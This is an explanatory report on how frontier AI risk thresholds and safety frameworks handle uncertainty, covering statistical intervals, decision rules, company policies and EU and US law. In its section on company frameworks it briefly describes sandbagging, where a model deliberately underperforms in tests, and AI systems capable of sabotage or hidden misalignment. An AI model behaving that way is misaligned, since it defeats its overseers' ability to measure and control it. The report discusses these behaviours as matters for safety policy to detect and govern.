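# Point estimates and uncertainty ranges in frontier AI risk thresholds

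## What a threshold is and where uncertainty enters it

A threshold in AI governance is a line that a company or government sets in advance and that should trigger a duty when crossed, such as notifying a regulator or adding safeguards before release. Thresholds apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most thresholds are a single number or description, but the evidence people compare with them is rarely as precise.

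### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider then has heavier duties, including model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

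A capability threshold describes what a model can do or help people do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. It has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and for a Critical model the same requirement starts during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can break into well-defended systems without a person guiding it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was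 rewriting the framework.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The clearest examples come from older industries such as aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. When an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. AI developers seldom work this way and, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes, mostly rely on capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk.

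### Point estimates and intervals

Suppose a tester gives a model 20 attempts at a hacking task and it succeeds twice. The point estimate, the single best guess of its success rate, is 10%. Twenty attempts are too few to establish the rate precisely, so a careful tester also reports an uncertainty range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Uncertainty range* defines this as an interval within which a result should lie at a specified level of confidence.

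There are two common ways to compute one, and Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide for people who test detectors, works through both for exactly these numbers. The first gives a confidence interval. Its lower end is the success rate at which two or more successes in 20 would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The result is a 95% interval from 1.2% to 31.7%. The "95%" describes the procedure: if testers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, as NIST's *Confidence interval* glossary entry explains. (This particular method errs on the wide side, so the share can be higher.)

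A credible interval combines the test results with a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each success rate seemed before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible beforehand, the 95% credible interval runs from 3.0% to 30.4%. Only someone who accepts that prior can conclude that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which is the conclusion most readers want to draw. Neither a confidence interval nor a credible interval is guaranteed to contain the true value, and the two can nearly coincide and still mean different things. *Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) gives a confidence interval of 66.85 to 67.35% for the iron content of a reference ore and a credible interval of 66.86 to 67.35%.

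The choice of method hardly matters when data are plentiful, but it can matter with only 20 trials. Lu applies three standard priors to the same two successes in 20 trials, and the lower end of the credible interval comes out at 2.1%, 3.0% or 5.0%. If a rule required the lower end to exceed 4%, the choice of prior would determine whether it was met. Adding trials narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. By Lu's formula, estimating a true rate near 10% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 35 trials, and estimating it to within two points takes about 865.

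### Measurement error, the proxy gap and disagreement about the line

Everything so far concerns error in measuring a quantity. Two other doubts surround a threshold, and no interval of this sort covers them.

One source of uncertainty is the proxy gap, the difference between what people measure and the danger it stands for. Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Both proxies are imperfect. Compute is the clearest example because it can be measured comparatively well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says compute has "fairly authoritative" methods of measurement but limited power to predict risk. Training compute doesn't reflect how widely people adopt a model or how much computation the model uses when it answers. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less training,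 so a small model can be dangerous while a larger one is benign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. An auditor could verify a figure of 1.10 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the last digit and still learn little about what harm the model might cause.

Capability tests are more closely related to harm, but they don't measure it directly. How much harm a capability causes also depends on who has access to the model, what they intend and how well potential victims defend themselves. If the tester in the example ran 20,000 attempts instead of 20, the interval around the success rate would shrink to under a percentage point, but the tester would be no more certain whether success at that task resembles success against a real bank.

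In principle, a risk threshold removes the gap between a proxy and the danger it stands for, because the quantity compared with the threshold is the danger itself. But that quantity has to be estimated, and the estimate is uncertain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to express cyber capabilities as expected annual damage, starting from worldwide cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year. The 90% confidence interval for that figure runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a tenfold spread before the effect of any AI model is included. Several later inputs, such as how much a restricted release reduces misuse, are the paper's own illustrative assumptions. An interval around the final figure would cover only the sources of error included in the calculation.

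The remaining uncertainty is about where to set the threshold, which is more a disagreement about values than a gap in the data. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges across industries and countries from one in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. That is a factor of 100,000 between two wealthy countries with competent regulators. Better measurement would not close this gap, because the figures reflect different views of how safe is safe enough. Participants at a meeting summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide how much of it is a value judgement.

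These three kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. Running more trials reduces measurement error, and choosing a better measure narrows the proxy gap. Disagreement about where to set the threshold has to be addressed through argument and political decision. When a company reports "10%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 32%", the interval covers only measurement error.

### Three places to write uncertainty down

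Whoever sets a threshold can put uncertainty into the line, the reported estimate, or the decision rule, which determines what feature of the evidence is compared with the line.

Uncertainty can be built into the threshold itself by replacing a single line with a band. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, under a principle common in British safety law, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A band suits disagreement about where the threshold should be, because it doesn't require one exact value to separate safe from unsafe. It helps much less with measurement error. If an estimate is 0.9 in 10,000 but its interval reaches 3 in 10,000, it is unclear whether the risk is above the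 band's upper limit, just as it would be with a single line at that value.

Putting uncertainty into the estimate means publishing the interval with the result. Anterola and colleagues ask for this in their proposed minimum standard for cyber capabilities, which uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and they note that the exact interval for this result is about 3% to 56%. The interval is informative, but it does not by itself settle whether a model crossed a 20% threshold, and a company and its critics can each quote the end they prefer.

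The decision rule settles it. The table returns to the model with 2 successes in 20 and compares it with two imaginary lines.

| Value compared with the line | Line at 5% | Line at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval, 1.2% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Point estimate, 10% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Upper end of the interval, 31.7% | Crossed | Crossed |

The same evidence gives opposite verdicts, and the difference lies in who carries the burden of doubt, that is, which side loses when the evidence is unclear. A rule on the lower end favours the developer, who owes nothing until the crossing is nearly certain. A rule on the upper end favours the public. (Regulators can get a similar effect by moving the pass mark away from the legal limit, a margin called a guard band.)

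This choice can have large effects when there are few tests. Lu considers a detector that must catch at least 95% of radioactive sources. The rule fails the detector only if 20 tests show convincingly that it falls short, which means 16 detections or fewer. A detector that really catches 80% then passes 41% of the time, and one that catches 90% passes 87% of the time. Requiring the maker to demonstrate the 95% rate with 95% confidence creates the opposite problem, because even 20 detections out of 20 would not be enough, and it would take 59 in a row. The lower-end rule also rewards running fewer tests. With a threshold of 5%, 2 successes in 20 do not count as a crossing, but 20 in 200, the same success rate, do count because the lower end is about 6%.

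A decision rule can include an interval that has no effect on the verdict. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards when the lower end of the interval for its completion rate exceeds zero, so that the verdict does not depend on "a single noisy draw". With the type of interval they specify, however, the lower end is zero only when there are no successes. One completion in ten attempts raises it to about 0.3%, so a single success is enough to trigger the safeguards. If the threshold were 5% instead, the interval would affect the verdict. GPT-5.5, with 2 completions in 10 and a lower end of about 2.5%, would fall below the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with 6 in 10 and a lower end of about 26%, would exceed it.

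A decision rule can be stated without numbers. OpenAI applied an upper-end rule in words when it tightened its security because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it accepted the burden of doubt itself. The EU's compute threshold also assigns a burden, but for doubt about how well compute stands in for risk. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the classification stands.

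### Honesty and enforceability

Any proposal to replace a single number with a range or a probability should be assessed on whether it would help developers convey uncertainty more honestly and whether it would make the threshold easier to enforce.

A threshold is honest, as the term is used here, if it does not imply more knowledge than there is. It fails this test if a reader who takes the wording and the reported results at face value would come away surer than the evidence allows, about either the measured quantity or the danger. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the simulated attack, and Anterola and colleagues list its completion rate as below 5%. Ten failures on their own are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 31%, so that entry fails the test unless other evidence supports it. A number given without a range can still pass, as the Act's figure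 of 10²⁵ FLOP does, because the Act uses it to create a presumption that a provider can contest, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it as technology changes. The same figure would fail as a claim that danger begins there.

Here, a threshold is enforceable if someone outside the company, using evidence they can obtain or compel, could show that the model crossed the line and that the company did not do what it was required to do, even if the company disputes it. This requires access, as well as a fixed quantity, method and decision rule. Anterola and colleagues call their own standard "verifiable now but not yet enforceable" because outsiders can run the simulated attack, but no official body can compel the audits needed to check a company's safeguards or punish unsupported claims. Their sense of "enforceable" is stricter because it requires penalties as well as proof. Both senses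 require proof first, which is especially hard to get for risk thresholds because a regulator may have to produce its own risk estimate to challenge the company's.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's statement that current evaluations do not allow "a fixed set of quantitative metrics", and that it therefore uses expert deliberation to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. This may well be an honest description of the science, but it leaves outsiders almost nothing to check, because a company that deliberates and reaches a convenient answer has still followed its policy. The evaluators gave the developer 0% for quantitatively defined thresholds and asked it to publish the tests and cut-offs it currently uses, set conservatively until better ones exist. That request seems reasonable, because a number labelled as provisional does not overstate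 what is known, and outsiders can hold the company to it.

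## How company policies and laws word their thresholds

Compute thresholds are exact numbers, but most capability thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningful", which leave a wide band of models that could fall on either side. AI thresholds are often criticized as falsely exact, but most capability thresholds are closer to being too vague. Companies still treat a crossing as yes-or-no, so their interpretation of the words hides the uncertainty. Company policies and laws rarely give ranges or probabilities.

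### Exact numbers in the laws

California and New York set their compute thresholds ten times higher than the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. All three thresholds are more precise than the estimates of training compute compared with them. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, accept a 30% error in those estimates.

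In Europe, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can contest the presumption that follows. SB 53 doesn't allow this, because the threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model. A model trained with slightly less compute falls outside that definition, however dangerous it is. The cutoff is crude, but it isn't falsely exact, because it defines which models the law covers and doesn't estimate how dangerous they are.

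SB 53 also quantifies harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a lawyer could apply the word to a one-in-ten chance or, because the harm is so large, to a one-in-10,000 chance.

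Company definitions of harm follow the same pattern. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, this framework defines a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls its foundation, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a financial threshold more than a hundred times higher. xAI's framework of August 2025 uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. All these figures describe outcomes to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the research group SaferAI, found no company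 that said what probability of such an outcome it would accept.

None of the three laws sets a capability threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities.

### Vague words in the company frameworks

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version on 2 December. OpenAI's are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which it was still applying to Astra in September 2026 despite the rewrite reported in August. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains in April 2026. The table gives examples from these policies,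 using version 3.0 for Google DeepMind, and from the versions of Meta's and xAI's policies that SaferAI reviewed.

| Company and subject | Deciding words | Numbers attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | A team with millions of dollars; perhaps hundreds of such experts in the world |
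| Anthropic, automated AI research | "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers | Cost within a factor of 5 |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | None |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | fully automated AI research, or a "sustainably" faster pace | One-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 |
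| Google DeepMind, AI research | "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates | None |
| Meta, all domains | "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | None |
| xAI, shutting a system down | risks that are "material and unjustifiable" | None |

The phrase "significantly help" can be read in different ways. Suppose a trial found that beginners completed a laboratory task 15% of the time with a model and 10% of the time without it. One reader could call that gain significant, while another could require a tenfold gain. Recruiting more participants would narrow the intervals around both rates but wouldn't settle the disagreement. An outsider told only that the threshold was "not crossed" can't tell whether the evidence was clear or the company interpreted "significantly" in its own favor. If the threshold were a number, even a falsely exact one, the outsider could at least check the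 result against it.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, one way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework gives no figure for "many", so a halt can depend on how that word is interpreted. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the lower, High threshold for cyber "pretty vague". It also objected that the threshold requires automation, when a model might hugely strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. Clearer wording would not fix that second problem, because the threshold would still be in the wrong place.

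Where numbers do appear, they usually qualify the deciding words and do not replace them. Anthropic's factor of 5 is a loose tolerance on cost, which spares everyone a precise estimate. OpenAI's one-fifth looks like a firm test, since the framework translates it into a generation of progress every four weeks. But someone has to judge what counts as equivalent progress, and the pace must hold for several months, so the number can only confirm a crossing that happened some time ago. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which has no number at all. (Anthropic has a comparable clause about doubling the rate of AI progress.)

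The baseline in a threshold matters as much as its adjectives. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures substitution for weapons experts against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those baselines are fixed, but Meta's "uniquely enable" depends on what other models can do, because a model that matches a competitor's dangerous ability no longer enables anything uniquely. A model could therefore cross Meta's threshold and later fall short of it with no change in its abilities. OpenAI keeps its capability threshold fixed but may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer.

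### Probability without numbers

Some frameworks use words to account for uncertainty in their decisions. OpenAI tests any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. It starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and requires them for deployment once the model has reached High. This makes the two-level scheme less abrupt, since preparation begins before OpenAI decides that a model has crossed. These rules use three different degrees of probability, and OpenAI gives no figure for any of them.

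OpenAI relies on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed the actual threshold. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs these results with everything else it knows, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The framework treats test results as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because outsiders may find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI commits to accounting for this but gives no rule for how much to adjust. It is more specific about sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than it would in real conditions. One listed response is to use "a conservative upper bound" on the results that the model would have had without sandbagging. This is an upper-end decision rule, but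 OpenAI gives no method for computing the bound.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) also includes a probability. It applies to AI systems with enough trust, access and independence that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. This is a low bar, so a developer who is unsure whether its systems could do this has probably crossed it. Anthropic expects the safety argument to be fairly simple at that stage and to become more demanding as the risk gets harder to rule out.

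### How companies have removed numbers

Two companies, including Google DeepMind, made their thresholds less specific in 2025. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to historical rates. Version 3.0 also merged two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one shared definition. SaferAI's reviewers lowered their scores because of this loss of precision. Google DeepMind says the revision "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that most need strict governance. These descriptions can both be true, since a definition can cover a narrower set of dangers and still be harder to test.

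xAI's case is harder to defend. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August left them out. In between, in July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's figures, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes. The sequence does not prove that the result caused the deletion. But xAI published no reasons for the change, and so gave outsiders no way to distinguish a correction of badly chosen figures from a retreat. The August text kept a number for the harm to be prevented and dropped the numbers for the capabilities that might lead to it.

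Anthropic removed more numbers than either, over a longer period, and explained why. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance and called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods. The buffer was meant to ensure that the tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Other rules set how much compute testers should use to draw out a model's abilities (1%) and how often they should run full evaluations (every three months).

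These rules made it possible to see when the company had broken them. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year in its policy log and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It also reported that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, and that it had used rough predictions instead. The delay is trivial, but the untested buffer shows a real problem with exact margins, since a company can write "6×" into a policy long before anyone knows how to measure it.

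Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the prespecified evaluations, the 1% rule and the buffer, and lengthened the testing interval to six months. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or trigger a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new version instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, specified that if the company could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Uncertainty therefore counted against the developer, as it would under a rule based on the upper end of an uncertainty range, although the policy still did not define "sufficiently".

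Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had reached them. In biology, its main example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, as version 2.2 required, but said its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

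Anthropic cited measurement problems as one reason for the rewrite, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and higher-level safeguards that one company might be unable to put in place alone. Better tests would not have removed the last two obstacles, so the rewrite is not in itself proof that capability thresholds are unmeasurable.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that using or stealing their model will not make individuals or fairly small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This is in effect a risk threshold without numbers. Anthropic expects to follow the recommendation for these weapons but does not guarantee that it will. Its firm promises to delay development or deployment are narrower and apply only once it has, or is about to have, a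 model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If it then has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require itself to make a strong argument. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions.

An argument can express doubt better than a pass mark because it lets a developer report conflicting evidence and explain how much weight each part deserves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe hidden misalignment across its models' behaviour "very unlikely" and supports this with claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on particular grounds. Several moderately strong reasons can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on how independent they are, and readers can't redo that step from the words alone.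 Anthropic concedes a related weakness in its policy, that developers may differ greatly over what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

### How the frameworks score

SaferAI's review is the most systematic check on this wording. It scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, for version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI came second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

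The scores were especially low for risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost every other company scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. On that item, Meta received 10% for hoping that the field would learn to quantify risks, and OpenAI received 10% for quantifying only severity. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% for quantitative limits on how often safeguards against misuse may fail. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but did not appear to connect it to a specific harm scenario.

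These scores describe how much the documents commit companies to, not how safe the companies are. The reviewers acknowledge that a company could score well with a precise threshold set too high to catch anything, that scoring involved judgement, and that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Firm wording earned more than "may" or "as appropriate", so a company that honestly reserved judgement lost marks. That is a fair way to grade a document meant to hold a company to account, but less fair for one meant to help the company learn. The reviewers conclude that current frameworks are better at helping companies learn.

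The review also helps to distinguish what companies are unwilling to do from what they are unable to do. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Boards and auditors have long histories in other industries, so a company without them has mostly chosen not to adopt them. But usable methods for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe may not yet exist. A company that added a threshold of "less than 1 in 10,000 per year" to its policy would score higher, even though it could not reliably estimate whether it met that threshold.

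### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to making uncertainty part of the rule. Providers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may use other acceptance criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. It must include a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

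The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. The first is the source of the risk, for instance because a model may gain abilities after its assessment. The second is the assessment itself, since testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do and similar assessments may have been wrong before. The third is the safeguards, which attackers may get around. A statistical interval would cover only part of the second area.

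In effect, the Code requires a guard band without specifying its width. Anthropic's abandoned buffer shows why the drafters might have avoided a figure. A fixed multiple would be easy to check on paper but, for now, hard to establish in practice. Without a figure, though, a signatory can call even a very thin margin appropriate, and a regulator would have to dispute that risk by risk.

Elsewhere, the Code allows but does not require signatories to express uncertainty numerically. They may give a risk estimate as a probability distribution or as a verbal score such as "moderate". They must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A template from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on the Code and includes sections on risk acceptance and "estimated timelines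 to higher tiers". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on accepting systemic risk, and tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### What counts as a breach

A breach of the AI Act is easiest to show where the Act uses a number. A provider that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and doesn't notify the Commission in time has breached the Act, regardless of the model's capabilities. Failure to assess and reduce systemic risk is also an infringement, but proving it requires judging whether the provider did enough. A thin safety margin would be relevant evidence but not an infringement in itself, because the Code is only one way of showing compliance. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

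Under California's SB 53, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish the required documents or report serious incidents, makes certain false statements, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SaferAI's reviewers note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

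This gives developers a reason to draft vaguely, because a precise threshold makes a breach easier to prove. Imagine that one company promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 20% of 50 attempts at a specified attack, and another promises them for any model that it judges to provide significant help to attackers. Both then release the same model without the safeguards after it succeeds in 15 of the 50 attempts. California's attorney general could prove the first company's breach from the test log, but would have to show that the second company never made the judgement or did not honestly hold it.

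Several things weaken this incentive. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly delete a number as xAI did. The $1 million penalty is also small for companies with revenues above $500 million. Nor does the drafting record show that the penalty has caused vagueness. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework in August 2025, and Google DeepMind made updates to its safety cases discretionary on 22 September. Both changes came before California's governor signed the law at the end of September, though the bill was already public.

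Some companies also respond to legal liability by writing two documents. OpenAI says its governance framework addresses specific legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic similarly deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Having two documents may let a company state more precise thresholds in the voluntary one with less fear of a fine. But the regulator may then be unable to enforce the more informative document, depending on which one a court treats as the company's framework.

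Under the voluntary policies, outsiders can mostly check whether a company followed its procedures. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from that review. The reviewer could establish that Anthropic went more than six months without publishing a Risk Report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the argument in a report is strong enough.

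## Theory of deciding when a measurement may lie on either side of a line

When an uncertainty range includes values on both sides of a threshold, someone still has to decide whether to act as though the model has crossed it. They may fail to act when the model has crossed the threshold (a missed crossing) or act when it hasn't (a false alarm). How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be.

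### The costs of the two mistakes

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the line. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. A company that acts risks only a false alarm, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. A company that doesn't act risks only a missed crossing, so its expected loss is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

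p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm (M = 9F), the company should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad (M = F), it should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. Only the ratio of M to F matters, so nobody has to put a dollar figure on either mistake.

Comparing a best guess with the line amounts to choosing M = F. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the best guess lies above the line exactly when the probability of a crossing is above 50%. Otherwise, this is only approximately true. A company that checks a point estimate against its threshold is therefore treating a needless safeguard and a missing one as about equally bad, even if no one there believes that.

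If every success rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the tester's 2 successes in 20 attempts leave an 18% probability that the true rate is above the 20% threshold. A company would then add safeguards only if it considered missing a crossing more than about 4.6 times as bad as adding safeguards unnecessarily.

Each end of an interval also corresponds to a ratio between M and F. A 95% credible interval leaves a 2.5% probability on each side, so acting whenever the upper end is over the line means acting when the probability of being over the line exceeds 2.5%, which makes sense if M is 39 times F. Waiting for the lower end to cross means acting only when that probability exceeds 97.5%, which makes sense if F is 39 times M. The 95% level is a statistical convention, so a company that adopts either rule without checking the ratio it implies is setting that ratio by convention.

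### Guard bands

Inspectors of scales, speed guns and machine parts face the same problem, and they usually solve it by moving the pass mark. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces their standard guide, JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies. The guide separates the limit on the true value, T, from the limit on the measured value, A. The gap between them is called the guard band.

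Under simple acceptance, the acceptance limit A equals the legal limit, so an item passes if its measured value is within the legal limit. The chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% for a reading right at the limit. Guarded acceptance places A inside the permitted range, so an item passes only if its measured value is within the legal limit by a margin. Guarded rejection places A outside the permitted range, so that an inspector penalises someone only on clear evidence. For a developer that wants to show its model is below a threshold, guarded acceptance works like requiring the upper end of the uncertainty interval to be below the threshold, while guarded rejection works like requiring only the lower end to be below it.

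The width of the guard band follows from the cost ratio. Suppose the error is normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of u. If the reading is y, the probability that the true value exceeds T is Φ((y − T)/u), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations. Setting that probability equal to F/(F + M) gives the rule

act when y > T + z × u, where Φ(z) = F/(F + M).

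For M = 9F, z is −1.28, so action starts 1.28 standard deviations below the line. For M = F, z is zero and there is no guard band.

OIML gives an example of guarded rejection on a road with a 100 km/h limit. The police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before issuing a ticket. At that confidence level, z is 3.09, and the ticketing speed is 100/(1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. The table extends the calculation to other cost ratios and to an imaginary radar with an uncertainty of 10%.

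| Relative cost of the mistakes | Act when the probability of speeding exceeds | Trigger with the 2% radar | Trigger with the 10% radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 9F | 10% | 97.5 km/h | 88.7 km/h |
| M = F | 50% | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| F = 9M | 90% | 102.6 km/h | 114.7 km/h |
| F = 999M | 99.9% | 106.6 km/h | 144.7 km/h |

The police rule in the last row makes sense if a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as letting one speeder go. That ratio may be reasonable for a driver who was a few km/h over the limit and might end up in court, but it would be strange for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon.

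Default margins in official standards also imply how much worse a wrongful pass is than a wrongful fail. According to OIML, the international standard ISO 14253-1 set a default guard band of two standard uncertainties, which limits the risk of passing a bad item to 2.3%. The Bureau of Indian Standards, which adopted a later version, notes that the default is now a 95% probability of conformity. For a single limit, the new default implies that a wrongful pass is 19 times as bad as a wrongful fail, down from about 43 times.

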